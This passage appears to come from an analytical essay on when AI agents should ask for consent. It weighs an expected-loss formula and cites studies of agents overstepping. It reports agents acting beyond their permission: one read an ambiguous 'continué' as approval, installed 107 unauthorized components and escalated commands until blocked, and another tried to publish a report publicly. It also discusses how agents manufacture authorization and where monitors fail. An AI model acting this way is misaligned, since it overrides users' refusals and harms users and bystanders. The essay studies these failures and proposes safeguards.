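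When the possible loss is smaller, a low r can change whether the agent should ask. If the programmer would need 30 minutes to repair the damage, a question prevents 1.35 minutes of expected loss with the attentive reviewer but only 0.2 minutes with the inattentive one, which is less than the half minute the question takes. The expected loss from acting is 1.5 minutes with either reviewer, so a low r doesn't justify acting more freely. The formula compares only acting and asking, but an agent can also decide not to act or find a reversible way to do the task.

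Suppose the permanent deletion would save the programmer five minutes if she wanted it, for an average benefit of 4.75 minutes. Asking and then deleting if she approves leaves her 1.25 minutes better off on average if she is an attentive reviewer, but almost 22 minutes worse off if she is an inattentive one. In the inattentive case, the agent shouldn't delete the files even if she says yes to a routine prompt. It could move them to a folder that she can restore, which makes L small, or find a way of asking that she will read.

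If r falls from 17% to 5% over a long session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the expected loss prevented by a question about the deletion falls from 5.1 minutes to 1.5. Asking less often can help with this, since fifty trivial questions would take the programmer 25 minutes to answer and make the important one less useful.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks, limiting agents to between one and three questions per task. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question carried a basic penalty, plus more if it was hard to read or unnecessary, such as asking a customer to confirm her only order. The limits cut this penalty by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score with unlimited questions. When an agent also checked each proposed question against a record of the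 user's earlier answers, the penalty fell by another 13%.

An agent that had used up its allotted questions had to carry on without asking. This is tolerable when the agent doesn't know which colour of shirt a customer prefers, but running out of questions does not give it permission to cancel her order. The researchers exempted confirmations that the service's rules required, and a limit on questions about consent would need a similar exemption.

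How much trouble a question causes also depends on when the agent asks it. Wang and colleagues count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task separately. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it continues. The agent can also search old records in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Searching works better for facts, such as which time zone a sales report should use, than for permission, because an old email may show what the householder allowed last year but not what she allows now.

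### Whether the agent can tell that it should ask

The formula's reliability depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it imposes, and report that this matched or beat hand-tuned methods in four kinds of task. But when Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues adapted the method to their customer-service tests, it reduced neither the burden of questions nor the share that were unnecessary.

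Agents can also miss clear evidence that p is high. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The search displays one booking but reports two matches, so the agent has no good reason to assume the visible one is right. In 16 tasks of this kind, 23 of 36 older agents acted on the visible record more than half the time. When the search displayed both records, only six did. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never acted.

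Those newer models still acted in at least 93% of runs when the search showed only the first match and gave no hint of another. Zhao and colleagues prove that more careful reasoning cannot solve this. If everything the agent can look up is the same whether there is one reservation or two, it will act without asking equally often in both situations. To tell them apart, it needs a better search tool or an answer from the user.

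A simulated shop was used to test whether asking customers for their street would keep agents from changing the wrong account. The shop had a second customer with the same name and postcode, and when the search returned that customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the street in the search as well prevented the confusion and let agents complete nearly as many tasks as before, provided that the user knew the street and answered truthfully. The question takes seconds to answer, and users can't answer it with a reflexive "yes", as they can with "Shall I continue?"

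Agents that consult the user seem to overstep less. In the benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. This is only an association, since the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user was designed to refuse every forbidden action put to her, so r was close to 1. That makes the 14.0% rate striking, but an agent can ask about one thing and overstep on another.

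### The objection that consent is a right

The formula treats a wrong inference as a loss, like a delay or a broken plate. Critics can object that consent is a right and shouldn't be weighed against other losses. Suppose a robot lends the householder's bicycle to a neighbour overnight and gets it back undamaged before she wakes. L is almost zero, so by the formula, the robot should not have asked, even though it had no right to lend her bicycle.

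Zhang, Li and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a user called Emily asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself. All of them turn out to be unimportant, but she had asked only for suggestions. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, more than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks without direct harm, and a test for harm alone would have missed it.

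One reply is to include the wrong of acting without permission in L, so that L is never zero. The robot would then ask about the bicycle in most cases. If the householder were on a long flight and hard to reach, however, c would rise, and the formula might again favour lending it. But her being hard to reach is a reason for the neighbour to wait or borrow another bicycle.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) instead proposes a framework that weighs the benefit of an action against interruptions, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy, but forbids the agent from changing anything in the outside world when authorization is unknown. The agent may still ask for authorization. This handles the bicycle case correctly, because no amount of time saved can make up for missing permission.

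A strict limit also has a problem, because an agent is never completely certain what a person has authorized. The person may have misspoken, and a follow-up question might be just as ambiguous. An agent that needed certainty could never stop asking. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and it is reasonable to demand more when a mistake would be worse.

The objection therefore limits where the formula applies. If the householder has given no sign of consent and the robot can ask her, a low expected loss doesn't justify acting without asking. If she has told it to lend her things to the neighbour "when he needs them", she has consented to some lending, and the formula can help the robot decide whether to check that she meant the bicycle. Even then, under the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of agency law, which Zhao and colleagues quote, an agent who "should realize the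 possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act.

### How an agent manufactures authorization

An agent that needs permission to finish a task is a poor judge of whether it has that permission. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an example from a university laboratory. An agent had recommended installing a software tool, but the lead researcher decided against it after a second agent objected. The first agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher sent it a social media thread about the tool for discussion, and the agent presented the tool as the solution to a technical problem. He replied "continué", which he usually used to mean "keep talking".

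The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval". It added 107 components that nobody had authorized and overwrote the system's list of skills. When steps failed, it tried more powerful commands, until the system blocked one that needed administrator rights. All this took about twelve minutes. This is a single incident, and the agent had conflicting instructions to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. Still, the refusal was explicit and nobody had withdrawn it, while "continué" was at best ambiguous.

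People also read evidence in their own favour. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) cites studies in which people in legal roles found evidence more credible when it suited their side. Even without human desires, an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may learn to favour readings that let it finish. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes out often justifies a conclusion it had already reached. An agent's explanation of why it had permission is therefore weak evidence that it did.

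Obstacles make overreach more likely. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The user had wanted the report uploaded, but that didn't authorize Claude to publish it. In 87 pairs of tasks, Zhang, Li and colleagues found more overreach under ordinary pressures, such as an inconvenient procedure, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% compared with 17.6%).

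An agent can also keep looking until it finds something that resembles permission. Suppose the householder's agent wants to sell her old camera. It could check her recent messages, last year's emails, her shopping history, the wording of her original instruction and many other sources. If it considers 20 independent readings, each with a 5% chance of falsely looking like permission, the chance that at least one does is

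1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the agent would have to hold each reading to a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%. Real readings often overlap, and if they all repeat the same misunderstanding, checking 20 of them adds little risk. But a log that records only the successful reading hides how long the agent searched. Anyone checking it should also see the 19 readings that gave no support.

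Delegation can hide the same weakness. When one agent hands work to another, the second receives the first agent's instruction where it would normally see a user's message. Anthropic points out that the task then looks fully authorized, even if the first agent invented it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's original words.

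Finally, an agent may treat an unchallenged act as a precedent. Suppose a robot throws out three magazines on three different days and the householder says nothing. At first the robot has no idea whether she minds, so it puts the chance at 50%. If she does mind, she notices and complains about one discarded magazine in four. The chance that she minds but stays silent all three times is 0.5 × 0.75³, or about 0.21, while the chance that she doesn't mind is 0.5. After three silences, the probability that she minds is

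0.21 / (0.21 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

The robot should still think there is a 30% chance that she objects. If she noticed nine out of ten discarded magazines, the chance would be about 0.1%. Her silence is good evidence only if she would have noticed, which is one reason Simmons requires the silent person to know that consent is in question. The robot also cannot count its own acts, such as discarding a fourth magazine, as further evidence of what she wants.

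### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have a separate judge decide whether the agent has permission, as auto mode's classifier does. But a judge shielded from the agent's arguments also misses useful context, and it can still misread the user's words. AI judges have other weaknesses. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites evidence that models give way to confident claims and that specialized checkers become less reliable as other models learn to satisfy them. In the university laboratory, the second agent found and removed one unauthorized package during a routine review, but missed the 107 components until a fuller investigation days later.

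Even careful judges can disagree about scope. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that had permission to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, but also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went too far, while the AI judge treated the extra details as context. A second opinion can remove the first agent's bias, but it doesn't settle what a vague instruction permits.

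Another remedy is to fix in advance what counts as permission. For example, the rule might be that only a message from the householder naming the item authorizes a sale. This would stop the agent from searching 20 sources for a favourable hint, but such a rule also blocks things she wants. When Zhao and colleagues told older agents to do only what the user's words authorized, the share of runs in which they acted despite a reported second match fell from 54% to 9%. But most of the agents also became much less willing to act when only one record matched. People also find such rules hard to write, and in Yan's study they mostly chose to decide later.

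Refusals are easier to specify in advance because they need less detail. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce an earlier refusal until someone lifts it, instead of leaving it as a message that the agent may overlook. In their case, a block on installing that one tool would have caused the researcher almost no inconvenience.

An expiry date prevents an agent from relying on permission that the person has forgotten, but each renewal requires another question. Someone with 12 standing permissions would answer 144 renewal questions a year if they expired monthly and 12 if they expired yearly. Too many renewals would encourage her to approve them without reading. It may be better for a permission to expire when an event changes the reason for it. The householder's grocery order could pause when she goes abroad, and her permission to leave parcels in the shed could end when a lodger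 moves in.

An agent can also announce what it plans to do and allow time for objections. If the person agrees, this takes less of her attention than a question, but it delays the task and protects her only if she sees the notice. Zhao and colleagues also accept telling her afterwards if she can still reverse the act. However, agents don't reliably tell the user unprompted. When the researchers gave 13 older agents a way to undo their actions, some became more willing to act despite a second match. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

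Some effects remain even if the agent reverses the main act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, the first restaurant still has the address. If the user then withdraws her consent, other agents working on the booking may not find out and may carry on. A promise that the user can undo an action should therefore cover the information the agent has shared, and if it can't, the agent should ask before sharing.

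### People who never dealt with the agent

All these remedies work best for the person who gave the instruction. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts, point out that an agent may also affect bystanders who have never interacted with it. They ask whose consent should govern those effects but don't settle the question.

The calculation changes when a wrong inference would harm a bystander. If a programmer's agent asks her about deleting a colleague's branch, the question takes her time, but the colleague would bear the loss. If the agent counts only her losses, L is zero and it never has a reason to ask, so it should count the colleague's loss in full.

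Asking the programmer may not help either, because r measures how many unwanted actions the question stops, and she may not know what her colleague wants. Suppose the householder lets her agent record and transcribe a dinner with six guests. If each guest independently has a 10% chance of minding, the chance that at least one minds is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

The householder can carefully answer ten questions about the recording and may still not know that one guest is about to discuss his illness. The agent would learn more by asking everyone at the table once, before it starts recording. If one guest refuses, it can leave the recorder off. Asking takes little effort, and the householder loses little if she has to remember the conversation herself.

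People passing her front door are harder to ask. A camera that records the street may capture hundreds of them a day, and most will never know whom to contact. A sign on the gate helps those who read it, but someone who needs that pavement to get home can't easily refuse by walking elsewhere. Their silence would not meet Bolinger's requirement that people be able to avoid the behaviour that counts as consent.

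Requiring agreement from everyone an agent might affect would also be unreasonable, because many effects don't cross anyone's boundary and custom allows some small crossings, such as a passer-by appearing briefly in the background of a photograph. In other cases, the agent can often avoid needing consent by pointing the camera only at the doorstep, blurring faces or deleting the recording after the delivery. These measures lose some useful information, such as the face of a parcel thief.

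If the householder thinks catching thieves justifies clearer pictures, she has to defend that purpose on its merits and under local law. The passers-by have not consented, and her permission cannot replace theirs. Relatives are not a reliable substitute either, since some families overrule registered organ donors. A bystander who later learns about the recording should at least be able to find out who controls it and ask for its deletion, without having to become a customer of the camera's maker.
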